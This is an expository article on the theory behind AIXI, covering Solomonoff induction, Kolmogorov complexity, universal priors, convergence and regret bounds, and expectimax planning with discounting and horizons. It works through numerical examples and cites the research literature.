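# General AI built on Kolmogorov-complexity priors and expected utility

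## What ideas does the design combine?

One proposed foundation for general artificial intelligence is a mathematical description of an agent that could learn to act well in any world a computer can simulate. The agent treats every such world as a hypothesis and gives each one a starting weight, called a prior, which is smaller for worlds whose shortest description is longer. It revises these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a definition of ideal behaviour.

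Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses a thought experiment to explain why we need a definition of intelligence. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car would not be, because nobody has written down exactly what problem a driver solves. Hutter offers AIXI as the missing problem statement for intelligence in general. Decision theory determines what an agent should do once it has probabilities for the outcomes of its actions, but it takes those probabilities as given. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) combines decision theory with algorithmic information theory, which covers prediction in unknown environments but not action. The hope is that a prior over all computable worlds can supply the probabilities when the agent knows nothing.

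### The agent and its environment

Hutter models the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each possible history to the next action. The environment is also a rule, which maps the history and the latest action to the next percept, or to a probability for each possible percept.

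This set-up allows the environment's responses to depend on the whole history of interaction, so an action in the third cycle may change a reward a million cycles later. It also allows rewards to be rare. In a game of chess, the reward might be 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Hutter's version, the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, $r_1 + \dots + r_m$, over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. If the environment were deterministic and the agent knew it completely, the agent could find the best policy by checking every possible behaviour, provided that the lifetime and the sets of actions and percepts were finite. Hutter considers this solution unremarkable because it relies entirely on the unrealistic assumption of complete knowledge.

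The reward comes from outside the agent because, Hutter argues, people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. The agent and the environment are machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts. An agent modelled as separate from its environment in this way is called a dualistic agent.

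### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

Suppose a slot machine has two levers. The left lever pays 5 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The right lever pays 60 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If points measure utility, the expected utilities are

$$0.8 \times 5 = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 60 = 6,$$

so the agent pulls the right lever, even though it will get nothing nine times out of ten. Any dislike of risk has to be in the utilities already; the rule itself only averages.

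Suppose the agent does not know the odds on the right lever. The owner has set it either to "generous", where it pays out 10 percent of the time, or to "stingy", where it pays out 2 percent of the time. The agent thinks the two settings equally likely, so its probability of a payout is the average of the two, 6 percent. The expected utility of the right lever drops to 3.6, so the agent pulls the left one.

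Then a stranger pulls the right lever, and it pays. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of what happened if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E)$ is the overall probability of what happened. For the generous setting, this gives $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.06$, or about 83 percent. The probability of another payout rises to about 8.7 percent, the expected utility of the right lever rises to 5.2, and the agent switches. Its new probabilities become the prior for its next observation. This kind of forecast is called a mixture because it adds up the predictions of all the hypotheses in proportion to their weights.

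The agent's behavior in this example depended heavily on its even prior. If the agent had started with more than about 58 percent on "generous", it would have chosen the right lever at once. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the Bayesian framework has no rigorous general method for choosing priors, or even which hypotheses to consider.

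Equal weights, which seem natural for an agent that knows nothing, don't work when the list of hypotheses is infinite, because any fixed positive weight adds up to infinity and a weight of zero adds up to zero. Their effect also depends on how one describes the possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. An agent could treat every possible number of black draws as equally likely, or every possible sequence of draws. Both sound neutral, but nearly $10^{300}$ sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none, so an agent that treats all sequences as equally likely is almost certain in advance of a roughly even split.

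The design draws on two old maxims. Epicurus held that one should keep every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest of them. A prior can combine both maxims by giving every hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more. This requires a numerical measure of simplicity, which the design takes from the lengths of computer programs.

### Programs as strings of bits

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, has a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the standard construction for encoding these machines as data. Each list of rules can be written as a finite string of bits, so all the machines can be numbered $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. A universal machine $U$ takes as its input a code for the number $i$, followed by a program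 $q$, and does whatever $T_i$ would do with $q$. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be a universal machine, as would a Python interpreter running on it.

A hypothesis about the world can be a program that computes what the agent will perceive, or how probable each percept is. The hypotheses this excludes depend on the Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine can carry out any fixed procedure a person could. Rathmanner and Hutter think computable hypotheses cover essentially every environment science deals with, though the machine also needs a source of random bits for truly random processes.

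### Prefix-free codes

The obvious scheme gives each program a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. This scheme requires some restriction on what counts as a program. Without one, the $2^n$ bit strings of length $n$ would each have weight $2^{-n}$, so the weights for each length would add up to one and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that Solomonoff ran into this problem and at first patched it with an ad hoc correction factor.

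The cleaner solution is to require that no program be the beginning of another. A set of strings with this property is called prefix-free. In Bédard's example, A is coded as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. A reader can decode the stream 0111010110 from left to right as ADABC, without spaces or looking ahead. If A were instead 10, B 110, C 1 and D 0, the stream 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

The codewords in the prefix-free code have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, so their weights sum to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = 1$. For any prefix-free set, the sum is at most one, which is called Kraft's inequality. To prove it, we write the numbers from 0 up to 1 in binary and let each codeword cover the numbers whose digits after the point begin with it. The codeword 10 covers a quarter of the interval, 110 covers an eighth, and in general a codeword of length $\ell$ covers a stretch of length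 $2^{-\ell}$. Two stretches can overlap only if one codeword begins with the other, which the prefix-free condition forbids. Since the stretches don't overlap, their total length is at most 1.

The weight $2^{-\ell}$ is also the probability that a sequence of fair coin flips begins with that codeword.

The theory makes programs prefix-free by using a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time, only moves forward, and must stop exactly on the last bit. Every program must therefore encode where it ends, which adds little to its length. A program that prints a million-bit string verbatim needs a few dozen extra bits plus a fixed overhead.

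### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen universal machine output $x$ and halt:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A million-bit string that alternates 0101 throughout and one that records a million flips of a fair coin are equally probable as outcomes of coin flipping, at $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ each. Program length captures the feeling that only one of them has a pattern, while these probabilities do not. On a machine that runs Python, the twenty-character program `print("01" * 500000)` produces the alternating string and takes 160 bits at eight bits per character.

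The shortest program that outputs the coin flips is almost certainly about as long as one that contains the whole string. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So the fraction of strings that have a program more than $c$ bits shorter than the string is less than $2^{-c}$. For a million coin flips, the chance that some program is more than 20 bits shorter is under one in a million.

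The phrase "a million coin flips" is short, but it does not count as a description in this sense because a program has to produce one particular string, and the phrase fits every possible result.

A string can also look patternless and still have low complexity. Bédard considers sending someone the first ten billion decimal digits of π. The digits appear evenly spread, so a code based on how often each digit or block of digits occurs saves no space and needs more than 30 billion bits. A program that computes π from a formula is tiny by comparison.

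The programs that halt form a prefix-free set, so the weights $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of a hypothesis's shortest program, add up to at most one. Rathmanner and Hutter can therefore use them as a prior over computable hypotheses, called the universal prior. Every hypothesis gets a positive weight, in keeping with Epicurus's principle of multiple explanations, and a hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with $1/1024$ of the other's weight.

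### Changing the universal machine

All of this depends on the choice of machine, or equivalently of programming language. This dependence bothered Solomonoff early on. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff (2026) reproduces his recollection of trying to find the fewest bits that could hold a given body of data, and of noticing that, for any string, he could choose a definition that packed it into a single bit.

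The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ of the usual kind there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV} \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The constant depends on the two machines, not on the object $x$. Putting an interpreter that makes $U$ imitate $V$ in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ gives a program for $x$ on $U$. The interpreter has the same length for every $x$, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most that length. The same argument works with the machines swapped.

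The invariance theorem holds for universal machines that can imitate any other machine using programs at most a fixed number of bits longer, which Bédard calls additively optimal. Bédard notes that a machine can be universal and still waste space, for instance by requiring its data as a long row of ones whose number encodes the content, and no constant bounds the extra length this adds.

The one-bit trick still works. Someone could build a machine with a favourite string wired in, so that the program "1" prints it. But any interpreter that lets an ordinary machine imitate this one must contain the string, so the constant includes the string's complexity. The theorem sets no upper limit on that constant, and a difference of $c$ bits in $K$ changes the prior weights by a factor of $2^c$.

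### Origins

Solomonoff set out the basic ideas in a technical report in 1960. In the journal version, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he assigned prior probabilities to sequences from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them, and warned that the paper held few rigorous results. He wanted a general theory of prediction and used complexity only as a tool for it. Andrei Kolmogorov reached the same measure independently through questions about information and randomness. He published it in Russian in 1965, and it appeared in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968). Gregory Chaitin was the third inventor, and Bédard dates his contribution to 1966. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's work drew little notice until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. They credit Leonid Levin with the rigorous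 framework in which people now state Solomonoff's theory. Levin and Chaitin introduced the prefix-free version of complexity in the mid-1970s. Hutter added actions and rewards to Solomonoff's theory in 2000 and published his book in 2005.

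## How does a prior over programs learn to predict?

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence by Bayesian updating of the universal prior. It does not choose actions. The predictor receives bits one at a time and, before each one, outputs the probability that it will be a 1. The restriction to bits loses little, since any digital record of the weather or share prices is already a string of bits. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification and other learning tasks also reduce to sequence prediction.

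A rule that assigns a prior probability $\xi(x)$ to every finite string $x$ fixes all the predictions. After the data $x$, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

$$\xi(1 \mid x) = \frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x)},$$

where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1. Updating the weight of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule and then averaging their forecasts gives the same number.

### Three hypotheses and four bits

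Suppose there are only three hypotheses, whose shortest programs are 3, 9 and 4 bits long, and the first four bits are all 1s.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 1111 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 64/512 | 64/67 |
| Four 1s, then 0s | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 | 1/67 |
| Fair coin | 1/16 | 1/16 | 2/512 | 2/67 |

The products add up to 67/512, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The next bit is certainly 1 under the first hypothesis, certainly 0 under the second, and 1 with probability one half under the third. The predicted probability of a 1 is therefore $64/67 + 1/67 = 65/67$, or about 97 percent.

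The first two hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the whole 64-to-1 gap between them comes from the prior. The fair coin started with half the weight of "always 1" and fell further behind because it gave the data a probability of only 1/16.

If the fifth bit is 0, the product for "always 1" falls to zero and stays there. The other two products are both 1/512, so the predictor weights them equally and gives a probability of 3/4 that the next bit is 0. If it is, the probability of another 0 rises to 5/6.

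### The sum over programs

The full theory replaces the three hypotheses with all programs. The universal machine still moves only forward through its input tape, but it now writes to an output tape that it cannot erase. A program may run forever, as the one for "always 1" must. Theorists call this kind of machine a monotone machine.

Now fill the input tape with fair coin flips. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

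$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

The asterisk stands for any continuation. The sum includes only minimal programs, meaning those that no longer output all of $x$ if their last bit is removed. Otherwise, it would count the same program again with every possible string of unread bits after it.

The sum includes the fair coin even though each program in it is deterministic. One short program copies the rest of the input tape to the output, and since the tape holds coin flips, the output does too. If the copying instruction takes 4 bits, the program that prints 1111 this way has 8 bits and a weight of 1/256, the same as the product for the fair coin in the table. Other probability distributions arise similarly. Leonid Levin proved in his 1971 thesis, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010),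 that a suitable process can turn fair coin flips into output with any computable distribution.

### The mixture over hypotheses

The other definition starts from probabilistic hypotheses, as in the table, and weights each by its complexity:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to a sequence beginning with $x$. The obvious class of hypotheses to sum over is all computable probability distributions, and Solomonoff studied that mixture in 1964. The trouble, as Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains, is that no program can list exactly these distributions, because no general procedure can tell whether a given program will keep producing output. Without a list, one cannot even approximate the sum.

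Levin's remedy was to enlarge the class slightly, in two ways.

The first relaxation lets some probability go missing. An ordinary distribution satisfies $\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) = \nu(x)$, since some bit must come next. A semimeasure only has to satisfy

$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

In the sum over programs, $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ can add up to less than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then compute forever without printing anything more. These programs count towards $M(x)$ but not towards either continuation. If $M(x)$ were 0.10, $M(x0)$ were 0.03 and $M(x1)$ were 0.06, they would account for the missing 0.01. Levin's construction needs this missing probability for a purely technical reason, though some theorists interpret it as the chance that the sequence ends or that an agent dies.

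The second relaxation is that $M(x)$ only has to be approximable from below. One can approximate it by running all programs in turns, first one step of the first program, then two steps of each of the first two, and so on. Whenever a new minimal program prints a string that begins with $x$, one adds its weight to a running total. The total never falls and comes arbitrarily close to $M(x)$, but one can never tell how much weight is still to come. A function that can be approximated in this way is called lower semicomputable.

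Apart from a technicality about the empty string, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the distributions that monotone machines produce from coin flips, so a list of the machines is also a list of the hypotheses. The mixture over this class belongs to the class, whereas the mixture over computable distributions is not itself computable.

### How far the two definitions agree

A program for a universal machine consists of a code for some machine $T_i$, followed by the input for $T_i$. If we group the programs in $M(x)$ by the machine they name, the sum becomes

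$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\text{length of code for } i}\;\nu_i(x),$$

where $\nu_i$ is the semimeasure that $T_i$ produces. So the sum over programs is itself a mixture, with weights that depend on the lengths of the codes.

Researchers have known since a 1970 survey by Alexander Zvonkin and Levin that each definition gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that, leaving the empty string aside, the priors that universal machines produce from coin flips are exactly the mixtures whose weights are positive, lower semicomputable and add up to at most one. To turn a mixture into a machine, they give each hypothesis codewords whose total weight equals the hypothesis's weight in the mixture. For one fixed machine, $M$ and the mixture with weights $2^{-K}$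 can still differ by a constant factor.

### Why the mixture cannot do much worse than any hypothesis

All the terms in a mixture are positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x) \quad\text{for every string } x,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of $\nu$. This property is called dominance. For the program version, Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005) gives the inequality as $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$.

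To turn this into a guarantee about predictions, we need a way to score them. The log loss of a forecast is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. A forecast of one half costs 1 bit, a forecast of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and full confidence in the right answer costs nothing. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, the losses add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. Dominance then yields

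$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x) \;-\; \log_2 w_\nu .$$

The left side is the mixture's cumulative loss, and the first term on the right is the hypothesis's own. The difference, called regret, is at most $-\log_2 w_\nu$. With weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, this bound is $K(\nu)$ bits. If a 1,000-bit program describes the world, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more in total, over all time, than someone who knew that program from the start. After a million predictions, the average excess is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

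In the table's example, suppose the sequence is four 1s followed by 0s forever. The hypothesis that predicts this has weight 1/512, so the mixture loses at most 9 bits. It actually loses about 6.6 bits, because the three weights add up to 97/512, which makes the hypothesis's share 1/97. About 5.1 of those bits come from the fifth prediction, where the mixture gives the first 0 a probability of 2/67.

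The inequality holds for every individual string, including strings that no hypothesis in the class would make likely. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that each computable forecasting method corresponds to a computable distribution, so a weather service's software counts as one of the hypotheses. Whether or not nature is computable, the methods that people can build are, and the mixture predicts as well as any of them up to a constant. However, an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can have this guarantee.

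### From small regret to correct predictions

Suppose the true sequence $\alpha$ is deterministic and some hypothesis with weight $w_\alpha$ predicts it with certainty. That hypothesis has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most $-\log_2 w_\alpha$. Each prediction that gives the right bit a probability of one half or less adds at least 1 bit of loss. In a world with a 1,000-bit description, where $w_\alpha = 2^{-1000}$, the mixture can make at most 1,000 such predictions.

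Hutter states the result as a bound on the total probability given to wrong bits:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - \xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})\bigr) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\alpha} = K(\alpha)\ln 2 .$$

Here $\alpha_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$, and the last step uses the weights $2^{-K}$. The proof needs only the inequality $1 - p \le -\ln p$, which holds for any probability $p$. Applying it to each prediction shows that the sum on the left is at most the cumulative loss in natural logarithms, which dominance already bounds. For a 1,000-bit world the bound is about 693. Because the infinite sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so the probability of the correct bit tends to 1. This holds, for example, for the binary digits of π.

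For random sequences, the most a predictor can hope for is to match the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that it does. If a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the data, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Bigl[\bigl(M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + \text{a constant},$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ denotes the average over sequences drawn from $\mu$. On average, every departure from the true probabilities adds to the regret against $\mu$, and the regret has a ceiling, so the departures must die out. With probability 1, the predictions converge to the true ones. On a fair coin, the predictor's forecast settles at one half and the next flip remains as uncertain as ever.

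A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 extends the same convergence to forecasts of the whole infinite future. Hutter also shows that $M$ can predict well even when the data come from an uncomputable distribution. For example, a coin might have an uncomputable bias, which no hypothesis in the class matches exactly. A simple formula still predicts such a coin well from the flips so far, and $M$'s loss exceeds the formula's by at most a constant.

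### When the errors come

The bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. A world may produce a million 1s and then switch to 0s, and its description can be short because "a million" is short. After $n$ 1s in a row, $M$'s probability for a 0 is about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This probability generally falls as $n$ grows, but it jumps up when $n$ has a short description. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a 0 is more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though very unlikely in both cases.

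Hutter admits that this looks odd but defends it by noting that some things do happen at simple numbers, as when programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. An observer unsure how many 1s have come so far would also have to average over the possible counts, which smooths out the jumps.

A further bound accounts for what the predictor has already seen. The expected error after the first $n$ observations $x$ is at most about $(K(\mu \mid x) + K(n))\ln 2$, where $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$ when it has $x$ as extra input. Suppose every observation is the same image. If the image takes a million bits to describe, the original bound allows errors in the hundreds of thousands. Once the predictor has seen the image, the rest of the world's description amounts to an instruction to copy it, so the new bound allows only a few errors.

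### Does simplicity do the work?

Rathmanner and Hutter regard the universal prior $M$, whose weights fall with complexity, as a formal version of Occam's razor. One of their arguments derives this preference for simplicity from indifference. They assume that some program of at most $\ell$ bits governs the world, and give equal weight to all $2^\ell$ bit strings of length $\ell$. A shorter program can be padded to length $\ell$ with any bits, so it appears among these strings many times. A 10-bit program appears $2^{\ell-10}$ times and a 20-bit program $2^{\ell-20}$ times, which is about a thousand times fewer. Letting $\ell$ grow without limit gives exactly $M$. They call this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor because it starts with no preference among strings.

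They also argue that the prior treats new theories as scientists do. One can always invent a hypothesis after the fact that just lists the evidence, but its description must be about as long as the shortest description of that evidence, so its prior weight is tiny. Their historical example is the Earth-centred model of the planets, whose defenders kept adding circles upon circles to fit the observations until Copernicus proposed a more economical arrangement.

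Another of Hutter's examples concerns general laws. Pierre-Simon Laplace took the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days. Treating every possible chance of a sunrise as equally likely beforehand, he put the probability of no sunrise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. The same model gives only an even chance that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years, and no chance that it will always rise, however many sunrises one has seen. The universal prior gives positive weight to the hypothesis that the sun will always rise, so evidence can confirm it. This doesn't depend on simplicity, since Hutter shows that Laplace's model can also confirm the hypothesis if one reserves half the prior probability for it.

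Sterkenburg makes a similar objection to the whole argument from Occam's razor, in a 2016 paper and in the 2026 chapter. The distinctive merit of these predictors is that they converge to the truth in every computable world. Dominance guarantees this convergence, and it requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. The proofs above never used the fact that simpler hypotheses have more weight.

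Sterkenburg also argues that one can define the same predictors without mentioning short descriptions. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), he replaced the fair coin flips on the input tape with bits from another computable source, which can be any that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. If the source is a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a weight of about 0.35 and the two-bit program 00 has a weight of 0.01, so the longer program counts for about 35 times as much. Yet across all universal machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same set of priors as the fair one. Together with the result of Wood and his co-authors about mixtures, this gives what Sterkenburg calls a representation theorem, in which fair coins, other such sources and weighted mixtures all define the same set of predictors. Only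 the fair-coin definition links a program's weight to its length, so the derivation from indifference applies only to that definition.

Wood and colleagues' work also supports this view, though they did not present it that way. They take a prior with the dominance property and change its first prediction to exactly 50-50, so the two probabilities sum to one. The new prior still dominates every hypothesis, up to constants, so the convergence proof still applies. But no universal machine produces it from coin flips, because every such machine has some programs that print nothing. A predictor can therefore have the full guarantee without being a sum over programs. They leave open whether the priors that universal machines do produce have any advantage.

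Hutter's work contains a partial answer to Sterkenburg. Consider any other prior $w'$ that a program can at least approximate from below. Hutter shows that, up to a constant,

$$K(\mu) \le -\log_2 w'_\mu + K(w').$$

A prior that can be described in 50 bits can give a 1,000-bit hypothesis a weight of at most about $2^{-950}$. No easily described prior can favour complex hypotheses in general, and none can improve on the universal prior's error bounds by more than a constant. A counting argument shows that, whatever the prior, the number of errors must grow in proportion to complexity for most worlds. For example, no method can beat chance on the first 1,000 bits when averaged over all worlds that output 1,000 arbitrary bits and then only 0s.

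This shows that some bias against complexity is unavoidable, but not that simplicity is a guide to truth. The constant also allows a prior to have almost any favourites, provided that the prior's description includes them. Sterkenburg adds that every probability distribution corresponds to some code in which likelier strings have shorter descriptions. Every predictor therefore favours strings that are simple in some language, so the advice to prefer simplicity means little until one chooses a language. For the same reason, he doubts that the theory can explain why neural networks that favour simple functions generalise well.

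The choice of language matters most when data are scarce. Swapping the weights of "always 1" and "four 1s, then 0s" in the table amounts to choosing a language in which the second is easier to describe. After four 1s, the swap lowers the probability of another 1 from 65/67 to 2/67. Both predictors have the same kind of guarantee. If the sequence is endless 1s, the original predictor loses at most 3 bits and the new one at most 9. If it is four 1s and then 0s, the bounds are reversed. Preferring the original predictor requires expecting that the world is more likely to be simple in the original language than in the new one, and no theorem about dominance justifies that expectation.

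## How are predictions turned into actions?

A Solomonoff predictor's forecasts don't affect the sequence, so the best forecast for the next bit is also the best in the long run. But an agent's actions can change its later rewards and observations. AIXI therefore combines the universal prior with planning, which is easiest to explain for an agent that already knows its environment.

### Planning in a known environment

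Suppose the agent lives for $m$ cycles and knows the environment $\mu$, which gives the probability of every percept after every history and action. In the last cycle, it should take the action with the highest expected reward. One cycle earlier, it can work out how much it would expect to earn in each situation that might follow, and add that to the immediate reward. Working backwards in this way gives a value for every history $h$:

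$$V(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[r(e)+V(hae)\bigr].$$

Here $e$ is a percept, $r(e)$ is the reward it contains, and $hae$ is the history extended by the action $a$ and the percept $e$. The value is zero after the last cycle. The sum averages over what the environment might do, and the maximum picks the agent's best action. The calculation, called expectimax, alternates between the two through a tree of possible futures. With two actions and two percepts, the number of branches quadruples each cycle and passes a million after ten.

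Hutter uses the agent's whole history to describe its situation, so he doesn't need to assume that situations recur or that the latest observation contains everything relevant.

### The formula for AIXI

AIXI replaces the known environment with a universal mixture. A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and it must print each percept before it reads the next action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in cycle $k$ as

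$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\dots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\text{length}(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program $q$ that prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when the universal machine $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, and these contributions add up to the weight of one complete course of events. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima are the expectimax calculation, and "arg max" selects the action that maximizes the expression after it. Roughly, the agent takes the action with the highest total future reward, averaged over all programs that fit the past, with shorter programs counting for more,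 and assuming that it will choose in the same way in every later cycle.

The formula needs no separate step for learning because its sum excludes any program that would have printed different percepts in response to the actions taken before cycle $k$. Bayes' rule would also divide by the total weight of the remaining programs, but the formula can omit this because dividing every action's value by the same number does not change the choice. Random environments need no extra term, just as the fair coin needed none in Solomonoff's sum over programs.

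Given a universal machine, a lifetime $m$ and finite sets of actions and percepts, the formula defines AIXI's behaviour completely, except when actions tie for the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximising expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI does this by construction, but maximising the average does not guarantee a high reward in the environment the agent actually faces.

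### The price of information

Suppose only two worlds fit the agent's history, and the program for world A is two bits shorter than the program for world B. After normalising, A has a weight of 4/5 and B has 1/5. A safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds. A risky lever gives 1 in B and 0 in A, so the agent can learn which world it is in by pulling the risky lever once.

Pulling the safe lever for all $m$ rounds earns $0.5m$. If the agent tries the risky lever first, it expects 0.2 from that round. It then keeps pulling the risky lever in B, for 1 per round, and switches to the safe one in A, for 0.5. Its later rounds are therefore worth $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ each on average, and the whole plan is worth

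$$0.2 + 0.6\,(m-1).$$

This exceeds $0.5m$ only when $m$ is more than 4. The test loses 0.3 in the first round and gains 0.1 in every later one, so with more than three later rounds the agent will run it without a separate instruction to be curious.

The result depends on the order of the maxima and sums. Over ten rounds, an agent that had to choose all its actions in advance would never pull the risky lever, for an expected total reward of 5. An agent that knew the true world before its first action would average 6. Expectimax gives 5.6 because the agent can base every action after the first on what it has seen.

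In this set-up, testing the risky lever is worthwhile only if the agent's lifetime, in rounds, exceeds the ratio of the two weights. If B's program were 20 bits longer than A's instead of two, the agent would try the risky lever only if its lifetime exceeded about a million rounds. An agent can therefore plan perfectly by its own beliefs and still never try the better lever.

### How far ahead to look

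Hutter considers the lifetime $m$ the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. People rarely know in advance how long they will run a machine, since that depends on how well it does. One common solution is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle $k$ by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. This is appropriate if the agent has a probability $\gamma$ of surviving each cycle. If the rounds were endless, the agent in the lever example would run the test only if $\gamma$ were above 3/4. But $\gamma$ sets a time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, which is as arbitrary as a fixed lifetime.

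The horizon can also grow with the agent's age. If the reward in cycle $k$ is weighted in proportion to $1/k^2$, a reward at cycle 141 counts about half as much as one at cycle 100, and a reward at cycle 1,410 about half as much as one at cycle 1,000. Hutter compares this to people, who at age $k$ seldom plan more than $k$ years ahead. He prefers a discount of $2^{-K(k)}$, under which even an enormously distant cycle keeps a substantial weight if its number has a short description. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function.

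Without a horizon, an agent may put off reward forever. In one of Hutter's examples, every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work entitle an agent to $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for 10 days and then resting for 100. The longer its life, the longer it should work first, so an agent that lives forever never stops working and gets no reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simpler case. The agent can press a button once, for a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it presses at step $t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing brings no reward, so no policy is optimal.

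A horizon that always extends ten steps ahead doesn't help here. At every step, the agent would plan to press the button at the last of the next ten steps, so it would keep postponing the press. With a fixed lifetime, it would press at the end. Maximising the average reward per cycle over an infinite life has a different flaw, because wasting any finite amount of time leaves the average unchanged.

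Hutter was unsure how much the choice of lifetime matters. It might matter little as long as the lifetime is very large and simple to describe, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles, or it might be a central problem for any planning system.

### Many problems in one form

Hutter's claim that AIXI covers general intelligence rests partly on showing that familiar problems fit the agent model. To turn sequence prediction into a task for AIXI, we treat each action as a guess at the next bit and give a reward of 1 for a correct guess. AIXI ought then to do about as well as Solomonoff induction, but Hutter could not prove it. For a version that looks only one step ahead, he could only prove a bound of about $2^K$ errors, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence, because his proof shows only that each error eliminates at least one program. He suspects that the true number is proportional to $K$.

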